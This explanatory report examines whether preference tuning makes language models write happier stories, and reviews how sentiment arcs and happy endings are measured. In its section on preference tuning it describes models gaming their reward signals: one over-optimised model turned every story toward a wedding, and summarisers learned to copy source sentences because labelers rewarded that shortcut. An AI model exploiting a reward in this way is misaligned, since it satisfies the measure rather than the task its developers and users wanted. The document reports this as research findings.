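# Positivity bias from preference tuning in stories written by language models: how it is measured and where it comes from

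## The question and the training stages behind it

Positivity bias in machine-written fiction is the tendency of language models to give their stories happier endings than human writers do. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text and then tune it to answer requests helpfully. Researchers who compared fiction by tuned models with human fiction have found more happy endings in the models' stories. Some of them suspect the cause is preference tuning, in which a model trains on judgements of which of several answers is better.

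Suppose, with invented figures, that a tuned model ends 80 of every 100 stories happily and human writers end 55 happily. The gap may exist because the preference judgements used to tune the model favoured cheerful stories. The model may also have picked up the habit earlier, from the text it first learned from or from example answers it imitated. Some of the gap could even come from the tool that decides which endings count as happy, or from the settings that control how the model picks its words. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of what goes into a model, and in what order.

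### From raw text to a tuned model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and other crawled sources. This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model that continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, and eventually a treaty on plant breeding. A base model asked for a sad story might write one, or might continue with a list of further writing exercises.

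Even a base model does not reflect human writing alone. The Olmo 3 developers deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a later 100-billion-token stage of training, before post-training began.

Post-training covers all training after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers to requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts. One prompt they give as typical of customer requests asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home, a plot that leaves little room for tragedy. More recently, the conversational version of Olmo 3 used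 more than two million SFT prompts, and other language models, including GPT-4.1, wrote most of the answers.

Preference tuning comes next. The model no longer copies a single good answer; it learns from comparisons between a better answer and a worse one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is that the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge will pick one answer over the other:

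P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73 times in 100. The reward model then stands in for the judges. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training moves the language model towards high-scoring answers while charging a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. A setting called β fixes the size of that penalty. If training reached its ideal endpoint, the outcome would have a simple form:

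new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to increase the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one.

The formula shows that a small bonus in the reward might be enough to change how stories end. Suppose a model ends 55 of 100 stories happily after SFT, and the reward includes a small bonus for happy endings, all else being equal. To reach 80 in 100, the odds of a happy ending must grow by a factor of about 3.3. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 0.12 is enough, and a reward model would learn a bonus of that size from judges who chose the happier of two stories 53 times in 100. These figures are invented, and real training runs stop short of the ideal, but a preference too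 slight for any judge to notice in their own choices could in principle account for the whole gap. The final share also depends on how often the model wrote happy endings before preference tuning, because the formula multiplies the earlier probability.

Preference tuning does not always use human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues collected human rankings on about 33,000 prompts, and they note that the result reflects the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labelers and researchers. The developers of the conversational Olmo 3 used about 260,000 preference prompts without asking people to choose between answers. For some pairs, they took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, reasonably guessing that the large model's would be better. For others, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. A trait that preference tuning strengthens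 may therefore reflect human taste, a judge model's scoring, or differences between large and small models.

Many developers finish training with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's work, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running code against a set of tests. In Lambert's rough account, SFT teaches the format of answers and basic instruction following, preference tuning mostly shapes style, and RLVR raises performance where answers can be checked. No program can check a story in that way. But the last stage of Olmo 3 also included general conversation, which made up about 50,000 of some 172,000 prompts in the conversational version, and a language model graded those answers. If story endings shift at a stage labelled RLVR, the grading model's bias may still be the cause.

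The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models internally, reports that the open model Apertus 1.5 goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. It also describes an Olmo 3 variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Such models are useful here because their developers release checkpoints, copies saved at the end of each stage, so anyone can generate stories with each copy and see where the endings change. Commercial developers publish much less. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" and the use of crowd workers for "preference selection", but did not describe post-training stage by stage. Evidence about particular stages therefore has to come from open models, which are not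 the ones most people use.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Three claims about tuned models are distinct: that they write happier stories than people do, that they write happier stories than their training text would predict, and that preference data is the cause. Writers on the subject conflate these claims, partly because evidence for the comparison with people is the easiest to collect.

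Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* that two plot shapes ending in a fall made up about 24% of human film synopses and 3% of those by GPT-4. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) reports that when people and a model took turns writing a story, the model's turns had slightly higher valence (how positive or negative the emotion is). *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) reports that model-written characters more often reach a definite conclusion, though this doesn't show whether the conclusion is a happy one.

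None of this identifies a cause. Tian and colleagues mention RLHF as "one possible explanation" for GPT-4's cheerful plots. They are right to be cautious, because their comparison included no base model. The table below gives the number of happy endings per 100 stories in three invented histories of the same tuned model.

| Where the habit arose | Human writers | Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning |
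|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 55 | 78 | 79 | 80 |
| Example answers | 55 | 56 | 78 | 80 |
| Preference tuning | 55 | 56 | 58 | 80 |

A researcher who compared only the human writers with the finished model would find the same excess in every case, 25 more happy endings per 100 stories. Preference tuning would account for 22 of those 25 if the habit arose during tuning, but only one if it arose in pretraining. In the pretraining case, there may be no excess over the training text. Perhaps 78 in 100 of the stories the model learned from ended happily, and the researcher happened to compare it with writers who used happy endings less often.

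The training stages are less separate in practice than in the table. The models that wrote SFT answers for Olmo 3, including GPT-4.1, had already been through post-training. If preference tuning made GPT-4.1 cheerful, Olmo 3 could have learned that cheerfulness by imitating its answers. In a comparison of Olmo 3's checkpoints, the effect would then appear to come from SFT, even though it began with GPT-4.1's preference data.

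### The base rate needs a corpus

Anyone who says that a model writes too many happy endings is assuming a base rate, the share of stories in some body of text that end happily. There is no single base rate, because all fiction, published novels and amateur stories are each defensible choices and may give different rates. All web text is a poor choice, because most of it is news, manuals, discussion threads and other writing without story endings.

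Hamilton and Mimno (2026) show in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* how much the choice of baseline can affect a result, though they measure word frequency rather than story endings. They had four current models write 20,000 stories and found the name Elias 2,428 times per million words. The rate was 2.7 in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, 4.0 in the fiction among Olmo 3's pretraining documents, and 52.7 in the stories in its post-training data. The models therefore used the name about 900 times as often as the published novels did, but only about 46 times as often as the post-training stories, which are the kind of stories used to tune such models.

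Emotional content also varies between collections of human stories. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of human stories by their dominant emotion. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together accounted for about 41% of sentences in fiction from *The New Yorker*, about 26% in stories that recruited writers produced from prompts, and 23% in stories from a public self-publishing site. A model whose stories came out at 25% would look subdued compared with the magazine but ordinary compared with the other two. Happy endings may not vary by the same amount, but these differences are reason enough to distrust any comparison with "human stories" that doesn't specify which ones.

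The right reference corpus depends on the claim. Literary fiction is the right comparison for a claim that a model's stories are more positive than those of literary authors, but a claim that they are more positive than its training text requires the fiction it trained on, in the same proportions. Outsiders can examine that fiction only for fully open models. The prompt also matters, because a model that had learned human habits perfectly would write happy endings at a different rate when told to "Write a story" than when continuing the opening pages of a bleak magazine story.

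### Three views, and what depends on them

One view is that preference tuning makes stories more positive. People and judge models reward warm, reassuring answers, and a model trained on their judgements carries that warmth into fiction.

A rival explanation is that the positivity comes from human writing and from sampling, the procedure that picks each token from the model's predicted probabilities. Much human fiction ends well, and sampling settings that favour likely tokens can make a common ending appear in almost every story.

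The remaining view, which draws on the results of Li and colleagues, is that tuning removes intensity rather than adding happiness. Tuned models write less conflict and more neutral narration, and a story with less conflict may score as happier even if nothing good happens in it.

A novelist who drafts with a model and wants a grim ending may need a clearer instruction, a different sampling setting or a different model, depending on which of the three views is right. Positivity bias also matters to readers, because a small number of models now write a great many stories, and a bias shared by those models would recur across work by people who never chose it.

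The question also matters for preference tuning in general, because happy endings would be a visible example of a trait that training strengthened although nobody had set it as a target. Answer length is a precedent. Ettinger and colleagues report that the preferred answers in their unfiltered data tended to be longer than the rejected ones, by more than 500 tokens in a fifth of the pairs. Models tuned on such data also learn to be long-winded. The developers responded by limiting the difference to 100 tokens in the conversational part of the data. A similar limit for happy endings would be harder to set, because a computer can count tokens exactly, but how happy an ending is is much harder to measure.

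## How the emotional course and outcome of a story are measured

Most attempts to measure how a story goes and how it ends derive from a diagram by the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. In an anthropology thesis that the University of Chicago rejected, Vonnegut drew stories as curves, plotting fortune from ill to great against time from beginning to end. A computer can't measure a character's fortune directly from the text, so researchers measure the valence of the language (how positive or negative it is) and hope that the two move together. The resulting curve is called a sentiment arc.

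### Building a sentiment arc

The first step is to score the words. One common tool is labMT, a list of words that paid online workers rated from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy), with 5 as neutral. Each word has 50 ratings, and the list gives their average: 8.50 for "laughter", 3.50 for "hospital", 1.90 for "evil". A program looks up the words of a passage and takes the mean, which Andrew Reagan's thesis, *Towards a science of human stories* (2017), writes in this form:

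valence of a passage = Σ (score of word × times it occurs) / Σ (times it occurs)

Both sums include only the words on the list. Users often leave out words that score within one point of neutral, because these words are frequent and would pull every passage's score towards neutral.

A short passage contains too few scored words for the mean to be reliable. In Reagan's tests on film reviews, word lists needed on the order of 1,000 words of text to separate positive from negative text with 95% accuracy. So the program scores a long window of text, moves the window forward a little and scores again.

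The width of the averaging window changes the curve. For example, a story might have ten equal segments whose valence, on a scale from −1 to 1, runs 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8. Scored one segment at a time, it falls to 0.1 and ends at 0.8. A window five segments wide gives 0.34, 0.26, 0.22, 0.26, 0.36 and 0.50. The fall and recovery are still visible, but the strongly positive ending now looks mild because the last point averages the whole second half. Wide windows also hide changes within a scene. Elkins (2026) argues in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* that moving fiction affects the reader at the level of word, sentence, scene and arc at once, and a single curve captures only one of these.

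Stories differ in length, so researchers then stretch or squeeze every curve to the same number of points, often 100. This makes the shapes comparable but doesn't remove the effect of segment length. Matthew Jockers, a literary scholar who wrote the best-known software for drawing sentiment arcs, noted that the longer segments of longer books tend towards neutral valence. A short story by a model may therefore look more emotional than a longer human one at every point, including the last, simply because its segments are shorter.

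Some tools also rescale the vertical axis, so that each story's lowest point sits at the bottom of the chart and its highest at the top. This suits Vonnegut's purpose, since he cared about highs and lows relative to the rest of the same story. But the rescaled charts cannot be used to compare how happily models and people end their stories, because a story that rises from 0.50 to 0.55 ends at the same height as one that rises from −0.8 to 0.8.

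The last two steps are to smooth out the remaining jitter in each curve and to assign the curve to one of a few standard shapes. Researchers have argued at length about both steps.

### Six shapes in Project Gutenberg

Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) made sentiment arcs widely known with *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*. They started with Project Gutenberg's roughly 50,000 free books and kept English works of 20,000 to 100,000 words that the library catalogue classed as fiction and that had more than 40 downloads. They also dropped titles containing words such as "poems" or "collection", which left 1,327 books. Other download thresholds, from 10 to 80, gave much the same results.

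"The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes" scored each book with labMT in windows of 10,000 words. The last point of the arc covers half the text in the shortest books and a tenth in the longest. Averaging over so much text can hide a grim final chapter or any brief event. One example in the paper is the arc for the last Harry Potter novel, which misses Harry and Ginny's first kiss. The method can't be used unchanged in experiments with language models, because a story of 1,000 or 2,000 words is much shorter than one window.

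Before comparing shapes, Reagan and colleagues subtracted each book's average valence, so a book that is cheerful throughout and one that is gloomy throughout have the same flat arc. The researchers looked for common shapes in three ways.

Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, finds a small set of basic curves that can be weighted and added together to rebuild every arc. A negative weight turns a curve upside down, so three basic curves yield six shapes. The first curve, a plain rise or fall, accounts for 30% of the variation between books. Hierarchical clustering starts with each book in its own group and repeatedly merges the groups that differ least. A self-organising map, a simple neural network, starts with 64 random arcs on a grid and gradually adjusts them to resemble the arcs of real books.

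The table gives the six shapes with the share of books nearest to each. The clustering totals cover only four of them.

| Shape | Course of the language | Ends | Share by decomposition | Share by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rags to riches | rise | high | 10.0% | 5% |
| Man in a hole | fall, rise | high | 11.2% | 30% |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise | high | 5.5% | – |
| Tragedy | fall | low | 30.7% | 32% |
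| Icarus | rise, fall | low | 12.9% | – |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall | low | 10.5% | 31% |

The three methods agree less well than Reagan and colleagues suggest by presenting all six shapes as their joint result. The self-organising map produced five shapes, with no Cinderella, and the share of Oedipus arcs is three times as high with clustering as with decomposition. Anyone who reports that a model writes fewer stories of some shape than people do should check that the result holds with a different method.

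Arcs that end low outnumber arcs that end high by about two to one under both methods (54% against 27% by decomposition, and 63% against 35% by clustering). These figures do not establish that most of the books end unhappily. The list of clearest tragedies includes *Romeo and Juliet*, in eighth place, but also Jane Austen's satire *Lady Susan*. If an adventure novel's last battle and rescue both fall inside the final window, the language of the battle will lower the score for the ending.

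The download figures also don't show a clear preference for curves that end happily. The median Icarus book had 97 downloads and the median man-in-a-hole book had 76, but a gap that small is weak evidence of what readers want.

The historian Ben Schmidt raised more basic doubts about the study's texts in *Plot arceology 2016* (Schmidt, 2016). He drew a random sample of 50 from the 1,737 works that Reagan and colleagues used in the first version. Only 20 were single novels or short stories; 18 were non-fiction and 12 were collections. The published version used a stricter filter, but it still lists a volume of criticism defending Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* among the purest examples of "rags to riches".

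Schmidt also objected to how Reagan and colleagues tested whether their arcs could have arisen by chance. They had compared real books with shuffled versions of the same books, and with nonsense that a simple word-chain program generated from them, and found that real arcs varied more and fell into clearer groups. But almost anything has more shape than shuffled words, so Schmidt proposed a fairer comparison with a random walk, a curve in which each passage starts from the mood of the one before and then drifts. Scott Enderle, commenting on Schmidt's post, ran random walks through the decomposition and got the same smooth waves.

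If Enderle is right, any slowly wandering curve may break down into the same six shapes, so finding six of them is little evidence about storytelling. The arcs would still show whether a story's language becomes more positive towards the end, provided that the software draws the end correctly.

### The dispute over syuzhet

In early 2015, Jockers's free software package, syuzhet, split a novel into sentences, gave each a positive or negative score and smoothed the scores with a Fourier filter. This filter treats a jagged line as a sum of slow and fast waves and keeps only the slowest, which in syuzhet meant three by default. Based on the package's results, Jockers announced that novels have six or possibly seven basic plot shapes.

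In March 2015, Annie Swafford warned in *Problems with the Syuzhet Package* that the package "does not work as advertised", partly because of its smoothing. The smoothed curve is a sum of a few slow waves, so it cannot dip in the middle without rising on both sides, an effect called ringing. Swafford demonstrated this on James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* by setting every sentence to neutral except a handful from the exact middle, where a preacher describes hell. The smoothed curve still rose into positive values on either side of the dip, and it looked much like the curve for the whole novel.

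Jockers admitted the "horrible, happy, phantom humps that do not exist in the story" but defended the tool as a way to show simple, relative shapes, in which a neutral passage is relatively positive next to a sermon on hell. Users could change the number of waves, and three had been chosen by trial and error because higher values gave curves too complicated to read. In another of Swafford's tests, setting the last third of the novel to neutral hardly changed the curve. Jockers replied that this was expected, because that third was already nearly neutral, with a mean of −0.05. When Jockers made it strongly positive instead, the curve rose.

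Schmidt (2015), in *Commodius vici of recirculation*, then found a worse fault than ringing. A Fourier filter treats the curve as repeating forever, so that the end of the story leads back into its beginning, and it bends the two ends towards each other. When Schmidt applied the filter to an artificial story that climbed steadily from −5 to 5, the result was a wave, so the filter cannot show a story that simply gets better or worse.

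At Schmidt's suggestion, Jockers tried the filter on *Madame Bovary*, whose heroine poisons herself, and the filtered line rose at the end. Jockers gave up the filter in April 2015. The April 2016 release, which Jockers described in *Resurrecting a Low Pass Filter (well, kind of)*, added the discrete cosine transform, a related method that does not force the line to start and end at the same value. With this method, the line for *Madame Bovary* fell at the end, as it should. In the current documentation, *Package 'syuzhet'*, the function for this transform keeps five components by default and returns 100 points.

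This fault matters especially for research on endings, because the old filter could invent a closing rise in a story that starts well and ends badly, and could hide the rise in one that starts badly and ends well. The 2016 release kept a corrected form of the old function alongside the new one, so a study that used syuzhet needs to name the function and its settings. Other smoothers also have problems at the edges; a moving average, for example, loses data at both ends. A researcher who only needs to measure the ending can avoid the problem by averaging the unsmoothed scores of the last few segments.

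### Detecting happy endings

A more direct approach is to have people label the endings of real novels and then test whether a program can predict the labels. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) describes how Albin Zehe and colleagues did this with 212 German novels from 1750 to 1920. Experts labelled an ending happy if the main characters' situation improved towards the end or was favourable throughout. Zehe and colleagues divided each novel into equal segments, scored the segments with an emotion word list and trained a classifier on the scores. The classifier reached an F1 score of about 0.73. F1 combines the share of happy endings that the classifier finds with the share of its happy-ending predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

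One difficulty is deciding where an ending begins. In *Analyzing Features for the Detection of Happy Endings in German Novels*, Jannidis, Reger and colleagues (2016) tried several ways of dividing the books because the length of an ending varies so much between novels. In the ten-segment example above, the ending scores 0.80 if it is the last tenth, 0.75 if it is the last fifth and 0.50 if it is the last half.

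A detector with that accuracy may suit a survey of many novels, but its errors matter when comparing people with models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that models end 80 of 100 stories happily and people end 55 of 100 happily. A tool that correctly identifies 75% of the happy endings and wrongly marks 25% of the others as happy would count 65 happy endings for the models and 52.5 for the people, reducing the gap from 25 to 12.5.

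Errors that differ between the two groups are more serious. Suppose that people and models both end 55 of 100 stories happily, but that models write warmer prose and the tool tends to classify warm prose as a happy ending. On the models' stories, it might correctly identify 85% of the happy endings and wrongly label 45% of the others as happy. It would then count 67 happy endings for the models and 52.5 for the people, a gap of 14.5 where none exists. A single accuracy figure can't rule this out. The researcher needs error rates for human and model stories separately, and for happy and unhappy endings within each.

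### Word lists, classifiers, judge models and readers

Word lists take very little computation, and anyone can check how a score was calculated. Their mistakes come from ignoring context. In Reagan's tests, one list counted words beginning with "laugh" as negative. Another rated English books of the 1940s as happier than average because it did not include "war". Reagan recommends ranking the words that contribute most to any difference between two bodies of text, and calls analyses that skip this step untrustworthy. For fiction written by models, such a ranking could show whether a higher score comes from words for events, such as "saved" or "married", or words for scenery, such as "warm" and "light".

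Word-list scores match a reader's judgments more or less often depending on how much text is scored at once. Jockers hand-coded every sentence of Joyce's *Portrait* as positive, neutral or negative, and found that scores from three word lists matched these codes for 50%, 80% and 84% of sentences. When Jockers averaged the scores over 20 equal chunks of the novel, agreement ranged from 80% to 90%, but with 100 smaller chunks it fell to between 58% and 77%. The evidence is thin because it comes from one reader and one novel, and with 20 chunks a single disagreement changes the figure by five percentage points.

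Reagan's results for single sentences look much worse. Of six lists, the one that classified whole film reviews best reached an F1 score of only 0.44 on their sentences, which is worse than guessing. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because each sentence in Reagan's test took its label from the whole review. If a rave review contained a sentence about a murder, that sentence was labeled positive, and a list that scored it as negative was marked wrong.

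For a larger check, Jockers later had people code 167,034 sentences, first to validate syuzhet and then to build a word list for fiction, according to the abstract of the talk *Sentiment Analysis as Proxy for Plot* (2016). A list will naturally do well on the sentences it came from. For a new round, reported in *More Syuzhet Validation*, Jockers hired six readers, three for each novel, who scored every sentence. Jockers still calls a sentiment word list a "fairly blunt instrument" that becomes powerful at scale. That seems right for random errors, which cancel out over thousands of stories, but not for an error that always favours one kind of prose.

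The word list must first measure the right thing. *Three Stage Narrative Analysis* (Khan, Ahsan and Hameed, 2025) applied the method of Reagan and colleagues to film scripts but replaced labMT's happiness scores with scores for arousal, the intensity of an emotion. It kept the names of the six shapes, so a film that builds to a massacre could be classified as "rags to riches" because its arousal rises.

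Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples and can partly account for word order and negation. They work best on text similar to those examples. Reagan trained a simple classifier on film reviews, and it classified 75.7% of single reviews correctly, more than any word list did. The cues it learned included actors' names. Reagan trained it five times and used each version to rank the sections of *The New York Times* by happiness. The Television section was the happiest in one ranking and the least happy in another.

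Classifiers have had similar trouble with fiction. One from Stanford agreed with Jockers on 60% of the sentences in *Portrait*, a lower share than two of the three word lists achieved, and rated the novel's opening line, which includes the phrase "very good time", as negative. *SentimentArcs* (2021) reports in its full title that even the leading language-model classifiers of the day "can struggle finding narrative arcs". Some classifiers don't score valence; the one Li and colleagues used sorts sentences by dominant emotion.

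*Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (Lyngbaek and colleagues, 2025) proposed a newer technique that doesn't need labelled passages. A language model turns a passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The passage's score is its position along a line from a set of negative seed words to a set of positive ones. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* used this method and found that the models had a slight lead in valence, less than a quarter of the typical spread between turns. The turns were only 25 to 30 words long, so the method works on passages too short for a word list. But it measures a passage's tone, which can't show what happens to the characters later in the story.

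A language-model judge can read a whole story and assess whether the protagonist ends up well or badly off. It needs no windows or smoothing, and it can follow a plot through irony. Scoring a thousand short stories takes little time or money. The method's weak point is validation. *Sentiment Analysis of German Sign Language Fairy Tales* (2026) used a language model to score fairy tales and checked the plausibility of the results against known patterns in the genre, including its tendency to end happily. That check may be reasonable for fairy tales, but it would be circular as a test of a judge for positivity bias, because a judge that rated every ending as happy would pass.

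Judge models have usually been post-trained too. If that training inclines a model to add hope when it writes bleak stories, it may also lead the model to judge such stories as more hopeful than they are. A fair test for this bias would use human-written stories whose endings readers have already agreed are happy or unhappy, with equal numbers of each.

Human ratings of the protagonist's fortune come closest to what Vonnegut drew, and the other three instruments must be checked against them. Jockers (2015), in *That Sentimental Feeling*, reports that David Bamman paid online workers to score the scenes of a text. Ted Underwood then compared their curve with the one from syuzhet, and the two looked alike. The resemblance is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about endings in general.

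Human ratings take a long time to collect, mostly because of the reading. At 250 words a minute, one reader needs about 67 hours to read a thousand stories of 1,000 words, and three readers need 200 hours in total. Readers also disagree, especially about ambiguous endings or stories with several main characters. They may judge a story differently if they know a machine wrote it, so the researcher should hide the story's source.

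| Instrument | Cost for 1,000 short stories | Evidence on literary text | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | seconds of computing | 50–84% agreement by sentence and 80–90% over 20 chunks, one novel (Jockers) | ignores context; needs long passages |
| Trained classifier | little, once trained | 60% agreement by sentence, one novel (Jockers) | fails on text unlike its training examples |
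| Language-model judge | low | plausibility check on fairy tales | may share the bias under study |
| Human ratings of fortune | about 200 hours for three readers | serve as the standard for the rest | disagreement; knowledge of the source |

The practical compromise is to have a judge model score every story and have people rate a random sample from each group. Comparing the judge's scores with the human ratings on that sample gives an estimate of the judge's error rates, which can't be determined from its scores alone.

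### Pleasant words and good outcomes

All three automatic instruments make it easy to mistake the mood of the prose for the fate of the character. One example is the sentence "By moonlight she carried a flower to the place where they had buried the baby, whose laughter she could still hear." On the labMT scale, "moonlight" scores 7.50, "flower" 7.88, "baby" 7.28 and "laughter" 8.50, an average of 7.79 out of 9. Only the word "buried" shows that the baby has died. A story that describes a narrow escape in the language of terror can lead to the opposite mistake.

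In a comment on Schmidt's 2016 post, Underwood described a casual attempt to separate Shakespeare's tragedies from his comedies by their sentiment arcs, which found no significant difference. Underwood pointed out that a method that can distinguish any two genres ought to distinguish those. Schmidt argued more broadly that Vonnegut wrote about good and ill fortune, and that a program meant to detect fortune should learn from examples people have labelled as fortunate or unfortunate. Tian and colleagues moved partway toward this by using adjectives about the protagonist.

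Studies of positivity bias report at least three different quantities, sometimes under the same name.

Average valence is the mean valence of the language over the whole story, which is 0.42 for the ten-segment story. It measures how pleasant the prose is to read, and it gives the last page no more weight than any other.

Closing rise is the mean valence of the final fifth of a story minus the mean of the whole story. The last two segments average 0.75, so the rise is 0.33. It measures whether the language becomes more positive towards the end, regardless of how positive the story is overall. Using a fifth is a convention, so a careful researcher would check that the result also holds for the final tenth or quarter.

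Judged outcome measures resolution valence directly. Readers or a tested judge model, given the whole story, rate how well or badly things stand for the protagonist at the end. A scale from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good) would be enough, as long as the instructions specify whose fortune counts and how to treat consolations such as a deathbed reconciliation.

The next table compares three invented stories. The first is the ten-segment story, in which a character loses a job and a marriage and rebuilds both. The second follows a contented family through an ordinary year, with valence flat at 0.6. In the third, a dying woman spends her last summer with her children, and the prose becomes more tender as her death approaches. Its valence scores are 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7.

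| Story | Average valence | Closing rise | Judged outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and recovery | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Contented year | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Last summer | 0.48 | 0.22 | −2 |

Each measure ranks the stories differently, and only the judged outcome shows which one is a tragedy. The contented year is the most positive by average valence but comes last by closing rise, below a story that ends in the protagonist's death.

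Tuning can also move the measures in opposite directions. Suppose a tuned model writes the story of loss and recovery with the same ending but a gentler middle, so that the five segments that were darkest now score 0.5 each. Average valence increases from 0.42 to 0.56, but closing rise drops from 0.33 to 0.19 because the character, who ends up just as well off as before, has less to recover from. One researcher could correctly report that tuning made the story more positive, and another that it made the ending less uplifting.

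## The view that preference tuning makes stories more positive

People who blame preference tuning for happy endings can point to two kinds of evidence. Some researchers have deliberately used human choices to make a model's fiction more cheerful, which shows that the method can have this effect. Others have found that tuned models write more cheerful fiction than people do, even when nobody has asked for it. Supporters of the view conclude from both that judges who only meant to pick the better answer also taught the models to be cheerful.

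### Training a model to be cheerful

The clearest demonstration is in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books. They then had it continue excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from the same collection, adding 24 tokens, or roughly a sentence, to each. Paid labelers saw an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the best, under instructions to reward the ones that were "positive and happy". The researchers trained the reward model on about 5,000 of these choices.

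Ziegler and colleagues then trained the language model on two million of its own continuations, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. They relied on that penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the labelers judged only its mood. Drift measures how far the tuned model's probabilities differ from the original model's, and they adjusted the penalty's strength during training to aim for a drift of 10 nats. At that level, the tuned model typically gave its own continuation about 22,000 times the probability that the original model gave it, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

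On 1,024 new excerpts, at least two of three labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations over the original model's 88% of the time. They preferred them 77% of the time over continuations from a model trained on the scores of a classifier that had learned sentiment from Amazon reviews. Collecting 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

In one excerpt, three people who want to help some terrified villagers walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying papers. In the original model's three samples, the visitors introduce themselves, ask for an officer or get a plain offer of help. In the tuned model's three samples, the villagers are in just as much trouble, but the police officer smiles every time, and in one sample his eyes twinkle as he listens to the visitors' tales.

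In this experiment, the supervised training on BookCorpus ended before preference tuning began, so the two models differ only in the preference tuning. Later comparisons with human writers lack this control. The result also didn't depend on careful judges. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired labelers only 38% of the time, on a four-way choice where guessing gives 25% agreement. A shared leaning was enough to change the model even though it was barely visible in single choices.

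According to an informal account among AI safety researchers, the only source for this case, a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model's text then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transitions usually made sense, but at least once the model stopped mid-story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. One proposed explanation is that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than any other happy event, so a wedding became the highest-scoring way to continue any story.

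This anecdote is secondhand and therefore weak evidence, but it goes further than the police station example, where only the mood changed. A wedding is an event, and comedies traditionally end with one. If the account is accurate, rewarding positive language was enough to change what happened in the stories, although nobody had rewarded any particular plot.

In both cases the researchers had set out to make the text positive. Companies that build assistants don't usually ask their labelers to reward happy stories, so supporters of the view also need to show that preference tuning can strengthen a trait nobody asked for. One example is the excess length of tuned models' answers. Ziegler and colleagues found another when they used the same method to train models to summarise. They told labelers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. After training on 60,000 of the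 labelers' choices, the models had largely stopped writing their own summaries and instead copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

The labelers preferred the model's copied summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick check on accuracy, since a sentence lifted from an article is usually true. If so, the model learned to copy because the labelers took this shortcut.

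Happy endings could have arisen in the same way. A busy labeler comparing two stories may find the warmer one more satisfying and mark it as better, without ever deciding that stories should end well. These experiments make that mechanism plausible, but only preference data can show whether labelers and reward models really prefer warmer stories.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 beside human writers

If commercial models picked up such a habit, their plots should turn out better for the protagonist than human plots that start from the same situation. Tian and colleagues made nearly this comparison. They collected 819 synopses of recent English-language films from Wikipedia, leaving out well-known films whose plots GPT-4 might have memorised. They changed the names and other identifying details in each film's title and opening situation, then asked GPT-4 to write a synopsis from the title, the opening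 and the genre. Each human plot and its GPT-4 counterpart therefore started from the same situation, so GPT-4 couldn't make its plots more positive just by choosing happier premises.

Sixteen annotators who had studied English or had experience analysing stories labelled 440 of the synopses, with three annotators for each synopsis. They chose from the six arcs that Reagan and colleagues described and a seventh with two falls and two recoveries, judging the protagonist's fortune rather than the mood of the prose. Their agreement was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

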